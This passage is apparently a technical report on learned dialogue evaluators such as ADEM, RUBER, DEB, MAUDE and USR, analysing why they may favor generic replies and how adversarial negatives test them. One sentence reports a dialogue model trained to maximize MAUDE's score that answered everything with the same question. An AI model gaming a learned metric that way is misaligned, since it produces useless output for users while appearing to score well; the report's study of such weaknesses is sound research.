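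The conicity measure comes from *Towards Understanding the Geometry of Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Chandrahas, Sharma and Talukdar, 2018). The paper studied models that represent facts, such as who is mayor of New York City, by giving a vector to each person, place and relation. Some of these models score a possible fact by adding and subtracting the vectors, and others by multiplying them. The vectors had high conicity in the multiplicative models but were widely scattered in the additive ones. ADEM's formula also multiplies vectors, so Sai and colleagues conclude that it crowds them together and that this crowding keeps the scores close together.

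The comparison fails because the vectors are trained differently. In the models that Chandrahas and colleagues studied, training changes the vectors themselves to give true facts higher scores. One way to increase the product of two vectors is to turn them towards each other, so crowding is a natural outcome. ADEM's encoder kept the same weights during training on ratings, so the scoring loss can't have caused the crowding. The encoder's earlier training on Twitter conversations is a more likely cause.

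Sai and colleagues also give an algebraic argument. Take two replies to the same context whose scores are s₁ and s₂, with s₂ the higher, and let d be the distance between their vectors. A reply a small step Δ from the first towards the second has the score

s = s₁ + (Δ / d) × (s₂ − s₁)

(The paper subtracts a constant a second time here, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The paper argues that the model can give nearby vectors diverse scores by making d very small, which would draw all the vectors together. But s₂ − s₁ depends on d. Because the score is linear, moving the two vectors halfway towards each other halves both d and s₂ − s₁. Their ratio stays the same, so drawing the vectors together gains nothing. ADEM is also trained to minimize squared error, not to maximize differences between scores.

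Crowded vectors, which point in similar directions, can still get widely different scores. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995. If the scoring weights are (0, 1), the scores are 1 and −1, and doubling the weights doubles the gap. The component the vectors share only shifts all the scores by the same amount. ADEM's vectors are also much less crowded than these. A vector whose cosine with the mean is 0.59 has 35% of its squared length (0.59 squared) along the shared direction and 65% outside it. Crowding could still narrow the scores a little, because ADEM's penalty on large weights discourages magnifying small differences between vectors.

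The shared direction may matter more for fixed replies. The same encoder produces the vectors for contexts, references and candidates, so the target vectors t against which ADEM compares candidates probably have a component in common as well. Writing t̄ for their average, the score is

score = (t̄′r̂ + (t − t̄)′r̂ − α) / β

The term t̄′r̂ depends only on the candidate, so it adds the same bonus or penalty to a reply's score in every conversation. "fantastic! how are you?" may simply have a large bonus. One could check this by using the released weights to calculate both terms for many replies and see whether generic ones tend to have a larger t̄′r̂, but Sai and colleagues didn't separate the two terms.

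### A limit of linear scores

Sai and colleagues make a sounder point about linearity that doesn't depend on conicity. Fix the context and the reference, and suppose that the vector of a third reply lies on the straight line between the vectors of two others, a fraction λ of the way from the first to the second. Its score must then be

s₃ = (1 − λ) s₁ + λ s₂

If two good replies score 4 and 3, a reply whose vector is halfway between theirs scores 3.5, however bad it is. Training on ratings can't change this, because it holds for any M and N.

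The limit holds only on the line segment between the two vectors, though the paper applies it to the whole subspace they span. Beyond either end of the segment, the score can rise or fall without bound. The limit also matters only if the encoder places bad replies between good ones, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. It could affect generic replies in particular. If the vector for "I don't know" were in the middle of the vectors for many good, specific replies, ADEM couldn't score it below the lowest-scoring of them. Sai and colleagues suggest a nonlinear score, which would remove the limit.

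### Better evidence on compression

ADEM's developers blamed the squared-error loss for the narrow range of its scores. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (Zhao, Lala and Kawahara, 2020) reports results that fit this explanation well. Zhao and colleagues collected ratings for 900 replies to conversations from DailyDialog, a set of everyday dialogues written by humans, and set aside 720 for training and 90 for testing. The replies ranged from good to bad, unlike the true replies Sai and colleagues used, so the spread of ADEM's scores can be compared directly with the spread of the ratings. The standard deviation was 0.51 for ADEM's scores and 1.42 for the ratings.

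ADEM's correlation on this test was 0.34. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.42, so an ideal squared-error evaluator with that correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.34 × 1.42, or 0.48. When Zhao and colleagues removed the 13 true replies from the test, the correlation fell to 0.25, which gives a predicted standard deviation of 0.35. The measured value was 0.30. The narrow spread is therefore roughly what to expect from an evaluator trained on squared error that can't predict ratings very well.

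Zhao and colleagues attribute the narrow spread of ADEM's scores to its comparison with the reference reply, and cite a theoretical proof by Sai and colleagues. Their own figures are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because on the full test the reference term alone had a larger standard deviation (0.52) than the context term alone (0.32). They say the full model relies so heavily on the reference that it doesn't make proper use of the context term. That may explain why the context term is weak, but it doesn't explain why comparing replies with the reference would narrow the scores.

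Their warning that the reference mainly helps an evaluator recognize the true reply is better supported. When the true replies were removed, the reference term's correlation with the ratings fell from 0.32 to 0.21, while the context term's rose from 0.26 to 0.28. With only 77 replies left, neither correlation was significant at the 1% level.

Another test removed the middle of the rating scale. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, trained ADEM further on DailyDialog conversations, with a target of 5 for every relevant reply and 1 for every random negative. ADEM's scores still clustered near the middle. They had a correlation of 0.40 with the two classes and classified 64.74% of replies correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The narrow range of scores therefore can't be due only to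 human raters giving many 3s. The squared-error loss would produce the same result here, because ADEM often couldn't tell the two classes apart. This test doesn't show how ADEM scores short generic replies, because the researchers told the writers of relevant replies to avoid them and also avoided them when sampling negatives.

### Lowe's retrospective

Lowe's own assessment, published in 2019, is harsher than the ADEM paper's. He now thinks that ADEM generalizes quite poorly, and writes that to his knowledge nobody has used it to evaluate a dialogue system. Part of his evidence is an email from a student who had tested ADEM on 84 replies in seven groups, with handmade examples. The average scores were:

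| Group | Mean ADEM score |
|---|---|
| Relevant, short | 3.5 |
| Irrelevant, short | 3.5 |
| True reply | 3.1 |
| Relevant, long | 3.1 |
| General | 2.9 |
| Trash | 2.9 |
| Irrelevant, long | 2.7 |

Relevant and irrelevant short replies scored the same, while relevant long replies scored 0.4 higher than irrelevant ones. Length mattered more, with short replies scoring 0.4 higher than long ones if they were relevant and 0.8 higher if they weren't. Lowe suspects that the trash replies scored as well as they did because ADEM replaces words outside its vocabulary with a placeholder and so never processes the nonsense itself.

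He cautions that the sample is small and unlike ordinary Twitter data. If the seven groups were equal in size, each had 12 replies. With a standard deviation like the 0.34 that Sai and colleagues found, the difference between two group averages would have a standard error of about 0.14. Chance could easily explain the gap of 0.2 between true and general replies, but not the effect of length.

Lowe also discloses a failed check that the ADEM paper left out. Before publication, the team ran ADEM on the ratings from their earlier comparison of automatic scores and found no correlation between its scores and those ratings. They had expected this for the technical Ubuntu conversations but not for the Twitter ones. At the time, they attributed it to differences in how the data was collected and in who the raters were, computer science students in the earlier study and crowdworkers in the later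 one. Lowe now thinks the team should have treated the result as a warning sign and mentioned it in the paper. The Twitter part had only 100 replies, but if ADEM's true correlation on such data were near the published 0.43, a sample of that size would be very unlikely to show no correlation by chance.

Lowe attributes ADEM's failure to generalize to a small dataset and human replies that were too short. The instructions asked crowdworkers for longer replies, but the pay was poor and there was no bonus for length. Judging by the worker IDs, he believes a small group wrote most of the replies as fast as they could. In early experiments, ADEM did very well just by giving short replies high scores. Lowe thinks the team's length correction probably didn't fully solve the problem.

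### Short replies or generic replies?

The student's results suggest that ADEM favors short replies more than generic ones. General replies scored 0.6 below short irrelevant ones and slightly below the true replies. The retrospective doesn't give the length of the general replies. If they were short, like "I don't know", ADEM scored them well below other replies of similar length, so being generic lowered their scores. If they were long, their low scores may be due to length alone.

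But length doesn't explain the scores of the fixed replies that Sai and colleagues tried. "I will do" is the shortest of the three, yet it scored about half a point less than "fantastic! how are you?". Shortening a reply doesn't reliably raise its score either. Removing the 25 most common function words raised the average from 2.75 to 2.80, but removing a longer list of function words lowered it to 2.69. Even keeping only the nouns, which shortens most replies drastically, left the average almost unchanged at 2.73. These changes are far smaller than the gaps of 0.4 and 0.8 between the student's short and long replies.

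ADEM may respond to a reply's style rather than its length, which would reconcile the two sets of results. If a few hurried crowdworkers wrote most of the highly rated replies, ADEM may have learned to reward replies that resemble theirs. A sentence stripped to its nouns is short but doesn't resemble anything a crowdworker would write. Lowe and colleagues give three random examples of replies that both a person and ADEM scored highly despite sharing few or no words with the reference. All three are brief and casual. One of them, "haha, anyway, how're you?", got a 5 from a rater and a stretched score of 4.2 from ADEM. It is close in wording and tone to "fantastic! how are you?".

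One of the same three examples is "i will do", a reply to a suggestion to send someone a link. Both its human rating and its stretched ADEM score were 5, but it scored no better than average when Sai and colleagues used it as the reply to every context. So brevity and a casual tone don't guarantee a high score in every context. Because the ratings were withheld, outsiders can't check how many of the crowdworkers' replies end in "how are you?" or what scores those replies received. They could still separate the three explanations by using the released weights to test ADEM on generic and specific replies of equal length, half of them in the crowdworkers' casual style.

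## Evaluators trained to tell real replies from random ones

Tao and colleagues trained RUBER without human ratings, using only real replies as good examples and random replies as bad ones. If RUBER favors generic replies, the cause would have to be the use of random replies as bad examples, not raters' tastes. We can work out what an ideal evaluator would do under this kind of training.

### How RUBER scores a reply

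RUBER combines two scores. One measures how similar the candidate is to the reference reply. To turn a reply into a vector, RUBER takes the largest and smallest values at each position across the vectors of its words. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two replies' vectors. Tao and colleagues note that common words have vectors close to zero, so rarer words supply most of the largest and smallest values. A reply made up of common words, such as "I don't know", should therefore have little similarity to a reference about a Turing film.

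The other score measures how well the candidate fits the query, which is the message just before it. RUBER ignores all earlier turns. A recurrent network reads each text forwards and backwards and converts it into a vector. A second network takes both vectors, along with a product of the two like the one in ADEM's formula, and returns a number between 0 and 1. For each real reply, training picks one random negative and minimizes

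loss = max(0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻))

where q is the query, r the real reply, r⁻ the random negative and Δ a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the real reply scores at least Δ more than the random one.

RUBER then rescales both scores so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and combines them by taking their minimum, maximum or mean. Tao and colleagues trained the network on about 1.45 million samples from Douban, a Chinese forum. They tested RUBER on replies from a retrieval system and a generative one, which nine volunteers rated 0, 1 or 2. The Spearman correlations with the ratings were:

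| Score | Retrieval system | Generative system |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Fit with the query only | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Maximum of the two | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Taking the maximum of the two scores was the worst way to blend them, and it did worse than the query score alone. Tao and colleagues call it too lenient because a reply has to do well on only one of the scores. They don't report which replies benefited.

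### What an ideal evaluator would do with a generic reply

Suppose that training shows an evaluator equal numbers of real and random replies, and that it uses the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy. This loss is −log s for a real reply and −log(1 − s) for a random one, where s is the score. For a given context c, a reply r turns up as the real reply with probability p(r | c) and as the random one with probability p(r). Its expected contribution to the loss is proportional to

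−p(r | c) log s − p(r) log(1 − s)

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives p(r | c) / s = p(r) / (1 − s), and therefore

s = p(r | c) / (p(r | c) + p(r))

Dividing the top and bottom by p(r) shows that the ideal score depends only on the ratio p(r | c) / p(r), whose logarithm is the pointwise mutual information. If the ratio is x, the score is x / (x + 1). The two replies to the movie suggestion from the start of this report, along with two others, would score as follows:

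| Reply | Probability in this context | Probability overall | Ratio | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question about the Turing film | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 0.99 |
| "I don't know" | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 0.67 |
| A reply equally likely after every context | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "My printer is out of ink." | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 0.01 |

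The ideal evaluator scores generic replies well below a specific reply that fits, as Mehri and Eskenazi predicted for the part of USR that they trained in this way. But it also scores them far above a specific reply that doesn't fit, so a generic reply is the safer choice when a dialogue system can't reliably produce a specific one that fits. If specific replies score 0.99 when they fit and 0.01 when they don't, they must fit more than about half the time to outscore a perfectly generic reply on average, and about two-thirds of the time to outscore "I don't know" in this example.

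The generic reply also has the highest average score of any fixed reply. The overall probability p(r) is the average of p(r | c) over all contexts, so the ratio x averages exactly 1 for every reply. The score x / (x + 1) rises more and more slowly as x grows, so any variation in the ratio lowers the average score. No fixed reply can therefore average more than 0.5, and only a reply that is equally likely in every context averages 0.5. A reply that is 100 times likelier than usual in 1% of contexts and impossible in the rest averages only about 0.01.

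The value 0.5 depends on the balance between real and random replies. With four random negatives for each real reply, the ideal score becomes x / (x + 4). A perfectly generic reply then gets 0.2, while the question about the Turing film still gets 0.96. The ranking of the replies stays the same, but attempting a specific reply now earns a higher average score than giving a generic one if the attempt succeeds more than about 21% of the time. Adding random negatives would therefore reduce the incentive for a score-maximizing system to give generic replies.

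RUBER's margin loss determines a generic reply's score less precisely. Suppose specific real replies score 1, unrelated replies score 0, and the margin Δ is 0.2. A generic reply that scores anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 then adds nothing to the loss, whether it appears as the real reply or the random one, because it scores at least 0.2 above unrelated replies and at least 0.2 below specific real ones. Only a margin of 0.5 would force its score to exactly 0.5. Tao and colleagues don't state their margin. RUBER's training should therefore place generic replies somewhere between good and bad specific ones, but it may put them close to the good ones.

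### BERT-RUBER and the value of the reference

Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues (2019) switched RUBER to the logistic loss in *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings*. They also replaced its word vectors with vectors from BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. BERT-RUBER combines these vectors by taking the largest value at each position instead of using a recurrent network.

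On 300 replies to DailyDialog queries, each rated by three crowdworkers, RUBER's query score had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with the ratings, and BERT-RUBER's had 0.45. Switching to the logistic loss alone, with RUBER's original word vectors and recurrent network, lowered the correlation from 0.30 to 0.25.

Adding the similarity to the reference made both evaluators worse, contrary to what Tao and colleagues had found. BERT-RUBER's correlation was 0.44 when the two scores were combined by taking the maximum, 0.34 with the mean and 0.09 with the minimum. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that differences in data or language may explain the conflict.

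The minimum can fail when a good reply differs from the reference. In their example, someone asks what the other person is shopping for. The candidate reply is "Some new clothes", and the reference mentions a gift for the speaker's mother. Suppose the candidate gets 0.95 for its fit with the query and 0.2 for its similarity to the reference, while "I don't know" gets 0.5 and 0.2. The minimum is 0.2 for both replies, so the good specific reply loses its advantage. The mean preserves half of the difference in fit, and the maximum preserves all of it. Comparing replies with a reference therefore doesn't reliably lower the scores of generic replies relative to good ones.

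The crowdworkers in this study judged how appropriate each reply was. When a customer asked to try something on, all three gave the reply "Yes, of course." the top mark, although it would suit many other requests.

### Why random negatives teach too little

A real evaluator has no access to p(r | c), so it has to judge whether a reply fits using whatever clues separate real replies from random ones in training. Random negatives make the two easy to tell apart. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) argue in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* that a random reply is usually about something else, so evaluators learn to look for similar content and overlook errors of logic, tense or speaker. For example, if someone asks what you are going to do on Monday, an evaluator may accept a reply about celebrating an anniversary yesterday.

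Random negatives also include some replies that fit by accident, and generic replies are the most likely to do so. In a training example from *PONE* (Lan, Mao and colleagues, 2020), the real reply is "My wife is coming to get me." and the random negative is "Are you serious?".

Training on random negatives teaches an evaluator almost nothing about fluency. The real and random replies come from the same collection, so on average they are equally fluent, long and bland, and no feature of the reply alone can help separate them. The evaluator may therefore score a scrambled sentence as highly as a normal one if the words are on the right topic.

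Sai and colleagues tested both weaknesses with DailyDialog++, the extended version of DailyDialog that they also used to train ADEM further. It has 19,071 contexts with five relevant replies each, and 11,429 of those contexts also have five adversarial negatives each. Annotators wrote these negatives as replies that reuse words from the context, or use closely related words, but make no sense there. In one conversation, a speaker boasts that push-ups are "a piece of cake", and one adversarial negative is an offer to give the other speaker a piece of cake before the gym.

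The test compared RUBER and BERT-RUBER with DEB, a new evaluator that Sai and colleagues built by training BERT further on Reddit. DEB learned from 654 million real replies and an equal number of random ones, using the logistic loss, so its training closely matches what the derivation above assumes. All the evaluators were then trained further on DailyDialog++ with random negatives only. The table gives each evaluator's accuracy on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant replies, and the share of adversarial negatives it accepted as relevant.

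| Evaluator | Accuracy, random negatives | Accuracy, adversarial negatives | Adversarial negatives accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-RUBER | 74.7% | 60.1% | 73% |
| RUBER | 78.2% | 65.0% | 48% |
| RUBER, larger version | 82.4% | 68.9% | 44% |
| DEB | 88.3% | 66.8% | 54% |

DEB's accuracy fell from 88.27% with random negatives to 66.75% with adversarial ones. It accepted only 11% of the random negatives but more than half of the adversarial ones, so it had learned mainly to recognize the topic, despite its enormous training set.

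The results for reversed replies fit the same explanation. RUBER accepted 77.5% of the relevant replies as written and 71.3% with their words in reverse order. DEB accepted 87.9% and 60.0%. DEB had also learned to fill in missing words, which may have made it more sensitive to word order.

These errors remove the advantage that generic replies have over specific wrong ones. An ideal evaluator scores a specific wrong reply near zero, so "I don't know" easily beats it. But if an evaluator accepts half of all wrong replies on the right topic, a dialogue system could score as well as "I don't know" with a nonsensical reply that repeats words from the context. Relying on shared topics may even lower the score of "I don't know", which shares no topic with any context. DailyDialog++ can't be used to test this because it leaves out short generic replies.

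Success with random negatives is also weak evidence that an evaluator will rank the output of dialogue systems well. Sai and colleagues collected human ratings of replies that five systems gave to 100 contexts. The Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.52 for DEB, 0.13 for RUBER and 0.01 for BERT-RUBER. Yet BERT-RUBER could separate relevant replies from random ones three times out of four, and its correlation with human ratings had reached 0.45 in its developers' own test.

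These evaluators don't seem to compress their scores as ADEM does. Sai and colleagues report that RUBER's and BERT-RUBER's scores for relevant and random replies were spread over the range from 0 to 1, and that DEB pushed its scores towards the two ends. When an evaluator can tell the two classes apart, pushing their scores towards opposite ends lowers the logistic loss. But the scores may bunch together on unfamiliar data. A version of RUBER trained on PersonaChat, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters, gave relevant replies on DailyDialog an average score of 0.17 and irrelevant ones 0.06.

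### MAUDE's wider range of negatives

The PersonaChat test comes from *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MAUDE, an evaluator that needs no reference reply. MAUDE uses a compact version of BERT to convert each turn into a vector, and a recurrent network to follow the conversation from turn to turn. Like DEB, it learns to score real replies close to 1 and negatives close to 0, but it uses six kinds of negatives. Three are damaged versions of the real reply, with words shuffled, dropped or repeated. The other three are fluent but belong to a different conversation: a human reply, a paraphrase of a human reply, and a reply generated by a dialogue model.

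Including a dialogue model's own replies among the negatives lowers the scores of generic replies, because the model overuses them. Suppose that "I don't know" makes up 1% of human replies in every context and 10% of the model's replies. If all the negatives are random human replies, its ideal score is 0.5. If half are random human replies and half are random generated ones, it makes up 5.5% of the negatives, and its ideal score falls to 1 / (1 + 5.5), or about 0.15.

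Sinha and colleagues retrained RUBER's query network with different sets of negatives, using MAUDE's loss instead of the margin loss. The average scores on PersonaChat, with MAUDE's own scores for comparison, were:

| Reply | RUBER, fluent negatives | RUBER, damaged negatives | RUBER, both | MAUDE, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reply | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Generated for this context | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
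| Human reply from another conversation | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Generated for another context | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

When the training included fluent negatives, RUBER scored generated replies far below random human ones, even when the model had generated them for the right context. The calculation predicts a difference in this direction because generated replies appeared in training only as negatives. When all the negatives were damaged, training did not require RUBER to learn whether a reply fit the conversation, and it scored generated replies slightly above the real ones.

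This is the closest thing to a measurement of how a RUBER-type evaluator scores generic replies, but it is indirect. Sinha and colleagues didn't label the generated replies as generic or specific, and they assumed that those generated for the right context meant the same as the real reply, without having people check. RUBER's scores may also reflect some trait of machine-written text other than genericness. The original RUBER wasn't trained on generated replies, so it could score them quite differently.

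Sinha and colleagues also compared the evaluators' scores, averaged over whole conversations, with existing human ratings of chatbots. The correlation with how interesting people found a conversation was 0.24 for MAUDE and 0.28 for RUBER. These weak positive correlations are some evidence against a strong preference for dull replies, although averaging over conversations can hide one. The correlations with inquisitiveness were much higher, at 0.73 for MAUDE and 0.58 for RUBER. The evaluators may score questions highly, which would also fit a later result in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022), where a dialogue model trained to maximize MAUDE's score on PersonaChat ended up answering everything with "What kind of work do you have?".

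### The missing direct test

There is very little direct evidence on how these evaluators score generic replies. Sai and colleagues tested ADEM by submitting three fixed replies after many contexts and comparing their scores with those of the real replies. The papers that introduced RUBER, BERT-RUBER, MAUDE and DEB don't report doing this with "I don't know".

Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2019) argue in *Predictive Engagement* that RUBER and BERT-RUBER judge only relevance, so they can't distinguish an engaging chatbot from one whose replies are relevant but dull. Their evidence is an example conversation with two chatbots, but they don't report RUBER scores for it. The argument also doesn't always hold for an ideal evaluator trained to tell real replies from random ones, which would give a dull reply a lower score if it were just as likely in other conversations. It applies better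 to real evaluators that check only the topic, since a dull reply can be on topic.

*Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020) tests dialogue models by counting how often they score the reference reply to a prompt higher than "I don't know." The same test would work for RUBER or DEB. An ideal evaluator should score the reference higher almost every time, except when the reference is itself generic.

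### Adversarial negatives as a remedy

Sai and colleagues showed that adversarial negatives can correct the reliance on shared words. Training DEB on both random and adversarial negatives raised its accuracy on adversarial ones from 66.75% to 92.65%, with no loss on random ones. A few examples produced much of the gain. Adding 1% of the adversarial negatives, about 500 replies, raised the share that DEB correctly rejected from 45.6% to 70.85%.

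Some of this improvement may come from recognizing how annotators write wrong replies. After the additional training, DEB did better on adversarial negatives than on random ones, which were supposed to be easier. The adversarial negatives are also longer, averaging 13.8 words compared with 10.1 for relevant replies. An evaluator trained on them can use length as a clue, which it can't do when real and random replies come from the same collection.

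People have to write these negatives by hand, so other researchers have tried to get them automatically. Lan and colleagues choose random replies that are similar to the real one, measured by the cosine between their BERT vectors. Gupta and colleagues generate new replies. One of their methods blanks out parts of a relevant reply and has a language model fill the gaps to suit a different conversation, which can turn a hotel guest's "I enjoyed a lot at the hotels" into a remark about a marriage. Another has a model write a reply to a different conversation using keywords from the current one.

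In a test where a ranking model had to pick the real reply over five adversarial ones from DailyDialog++, the keyword method raised the model's success rate from 68.4% to 78.8%. The fill-in method raised it to 75.8%, but lowered success against randomly chosen wrong replies from 84.9% to 82.1%.

These remedies target specific replies that don't fit the context, and they could raise the scores of generic replies. A negative that has to reuse words from the context is almost never generic. Gupta and colleagues' fill-in method also skips any reply with fewer than two words left after common function words are removed, which excludes many short generic replies. If such negatives replace half of the random ones, a perfectly generic reply will appear among the negatives only half as often as among the real replies, and its ideal score will rise from 0.5 to 0.67. If they replace all of the random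 ones, its ideal score will approach 1.

Adding adversarial negatives without removing any random ones would leave the generic reply's score at 0.5. But the evaluator would give lower scores to on-topic replies whenever it couldn't tell whether they fit, so the generic reply could still move up in the ranking. Lan and colleagues' method should have less of this problem, because it tends to pair generic real replies with generic negatives. Scoring "I don't know" with DEB before and after its adversarial training would show whether the effect occurs in practice.

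## USR and FED, which score replies with a pretrained language model

RUBER and its successors learned to judge replies by comparing real ones with random ones. USR and FED, both from Mehri and Eskenazi, rely heavily on a pretrained language model, which has already been trained to predict which words are likely to appear together. Part of USR's score is the probability the model assigns to the reply itself, while FED's score depends on the probability of certain remarks following the reply. These two uses of probability affect the scores of generic replies very differently.

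### How USR scores a reply

USR combines three scores from RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words in English text. Mehri and Eskenazi first trained RoBERTa further on the conversations they wanted to evaluate. They used two datasets: Topical-Chat, where each reply draws on a given fact, and PersonaChat, where it draws on the speaker's assigned character instead.

For its first score, a likelihood, USR joins the reply to the context, hides one word of the reply at a time, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that RoBERTa gives to the hidden words. The published formula puts a minus sign in front of the sum, which would give the highest scores to the least probable replies. The sign is probably a mistake, because Mehri and Eskenazi describe the score as a likelihood and use it to measure naturalness, with which it correlates positively. If the sign is correct,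 the bias described below is reversed.

Two details of this score favor short stock phrases. USR adds up the logarithms without dividing by the number of words, so long replies score lower. A three-word reply whose words each have a probability of 0.1 scores −6.9, while a twenty-word reply whose words each have a probability of 0.5 scores −13.9. RoBERTa also predicts each missing word from the words on both sides of it, and the missing word in "I don't ___" or "I ___ know" is easy to predict.

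The other two are retrieval scores. For these, Mehri and Eskenazi trained RoBERTa to tell real replies from random ones, the same task used to train the evaluators in the previous section. One version takes the conversation, the fact and the reply as input, and the other takes only the fact and the reply. Each returns the probability that the reply is real.

To combine the scores, Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a regression that predicts people's overall rating of a reply from their ratings of five specific qualities. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the actual ratings. USR keeps the regression but replaces each human rating with the automatic score that tracks that quality best. On Topical-Chat, the likelihood score replaces the ratings of how understandable and natural a reply is, and the retrieval scores replace the other three. On PersonaChat, the likelihood score replaces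 only the rating of how understandable a reply is, and the retrieval score that sees the conversation replaces the other four.

Mehri and Eskenazi chose the replacements and fitted the regression on the same data they used to test USR, so its published correlations are probably a little too high. A weight that suits an accurate human rating may also be too large for its noisy replacement.

### How people rated the replies

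The ratings cover 60 contexts from each dataset. Each Topical-Chat context has six replies: the original, a new one written by a person, and four from a neural dialogue model, each generated with a different method of selecting words. Each PersonaChat context has five replies, three of them from different models. Six dialogue researchers rated the replies, and three of them scored each one. They judged whether each reply was understandable and whether it used the fact (0 or 1). They also rated how natural it was, how interesting it was and how well it kept to the context (1 to 3), and its overall quality (1 to 5).

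These instructions come closer to measuring genericness than those for ADEM's raters. A reply gets a 1 for interest if it is "generic and dull", a 2 if it offers something like an opinion, and a 3 if it is very interesting or presents an interesting fact. A bare "i agree" gets a 1, but an example that follows those words with a fact about the film *Space Jam* gets a 3. The interest rating is still only a stand-in for specificity, because a reply like "They were!", the answer to the question about oysters, can be specific to its conversation without being very interesting.

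The overall scale also puts generic replies in the middle. A valid but otherwise poor reply gets a 2, and a reply with no negative or positive qualities gets a 3. An evaluator that matched these ratings would score a generic reply well below a good specific one.

### Why a likelihood score favors common sentences

Rearranging the definition of pointwise mutual information, with r for the reply and c for the context, gives

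log p(r | c) = pointwise mutual information + log p(r)

A likelihood score therefore has one part that depends on how well the reply suits the context and another that depends only on how common the reply is. The second part raises the score of common replies in every conversation. USR's score isn't exactly log p(r | c), because RoBERTa sees the words on both sides of each gap, but it should behave similarly.

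The two replies to the movie suggestion show how large the bonus can be. The context makes the question about the Turing film a hundred times likelier than usual, and "I don't know" only twice as likely:

| Reply | Mutual information | log p(r) | log p(r \| c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question about the Turing film | 4.6 | −16.1 | −11.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0.7 | −4.6 | −3.9 |

The film question scores 3.9 points higher than "I don't know" on mutual information but 11.5 lower on log p(r), so its total is 7.6 lower. For the totals to be equal, the film question would have to be 200,000 times more likely in this context than it usually is.

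Specific replies are at a disadvantage partly because people can word them in many ways. Suppose one person in a hundred would respond to the suggestion by asking about the Turing film, and could word the question in 1,000 equally likely ways. Each wording then has a probability of 1 in 100,000, as in the example. "I don't know" has few variants, so most of its probability falls on one wording.

Dialogue models show the same effect when they score replies by likelihood. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and reported its average log-likelihoods for possible replies in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. After "what is your name?", "I don't know." scored −0.91 and "My name is Robert." scored −1.55. After "How old are you?", "I don't know." scored −0.79 and "Twenty-five." scored −1.64. Because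 these are averages, the length of the replies doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues picked the specific replies by hand to illustrate the problem, but the generic ones were the model's top choices. They attributed the problem partly to the frequency of generic phrases, since 0.45% of all the training sentences contained "I don't know". To correct for this frequency, they proposed subtracting some or all of log p(r) when choosing a reply.

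USR's retrieval scores favor the film question, because an ideal classifier's score depends only on mutual information. It would score the film question 0.99 and "I don't know" 0.67. The overall ranking depends on how USR's regression weights the two kinds of score. "I don't know" is 7.6 points ahead on log-likelihood and 0.32 behind on retrieval, so it would still rank higher if one point of log-likelihood counted for more than about 0.04 of retrieval score.

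### What USR's correlations show about dull replies

Mehri and Eskenazi give USR's Spearman correlation with overall quality as 0.42 on Topical-Chat and 0.48 on PersonaChat. The second figure appears to be a mistake, since their tables give 0.48 for the retrieval score alone. The Pearson and Spearman column labels are also swapped between the main text and the appendix. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) recalculated several word-overlap scores on the same data in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, and their results match the appendix. Under the appendix's labels, USR's Spearman correlation on PersonaChat is 0.41. The table below gives the appendix's Spearman correlations for three of the ratings.

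| Score | Topical-Chat, overall | Topical-Chat, context | Topical-Chat, interesting | PersonaChat, overall | PersonaChat, context | PersonaChat, interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.21 | −0.10 |
| Retrieval, conversation and fact | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Retrieval, fact only | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.41 | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

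On Topical-Chat, USR tends to give dull replies lower scores, but this result may overstate how well it detects dullness. A fifth of the replies in the test were newly written by humans and had an average interest rating of 2.90, while the averages for the machine replies ranged from 1.72 to 1.94. An evaluator that could only tell human replies from machine ones would therefore also correlate with interest.

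On PersonaChat, USR's scores barely correlate with how interesting people found the replies, because USR includes the likelihood score. USR combines only two different scores there, the likelihood and the retrieval score that takes the conversation as input. Without the likelihood, USR would rank the replies exactly as the retrieval score does, and its correlation with interest would be 0.26 instead of 0.02. Including the likelihood also lowered the correlation with overall quality from 0.61 to 0.41.

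The likelihood score probably does better on Topical-Chat because many of the machine replies there are garbled. Raters found only 48% to 60% of them understandable, compared with 99% of the new human replies. Language models are good at detecting garbled text, and garbled replies get low ratings for everything. On PersonaChat, raters could understand at least 92% of each model's replies. Because so few replies there are garbled, the likelihood score mostly reflects how common and how short a reply is. If this explanation is right, the bonus for common sentences does more harm when the systems under evaluation are fluent.

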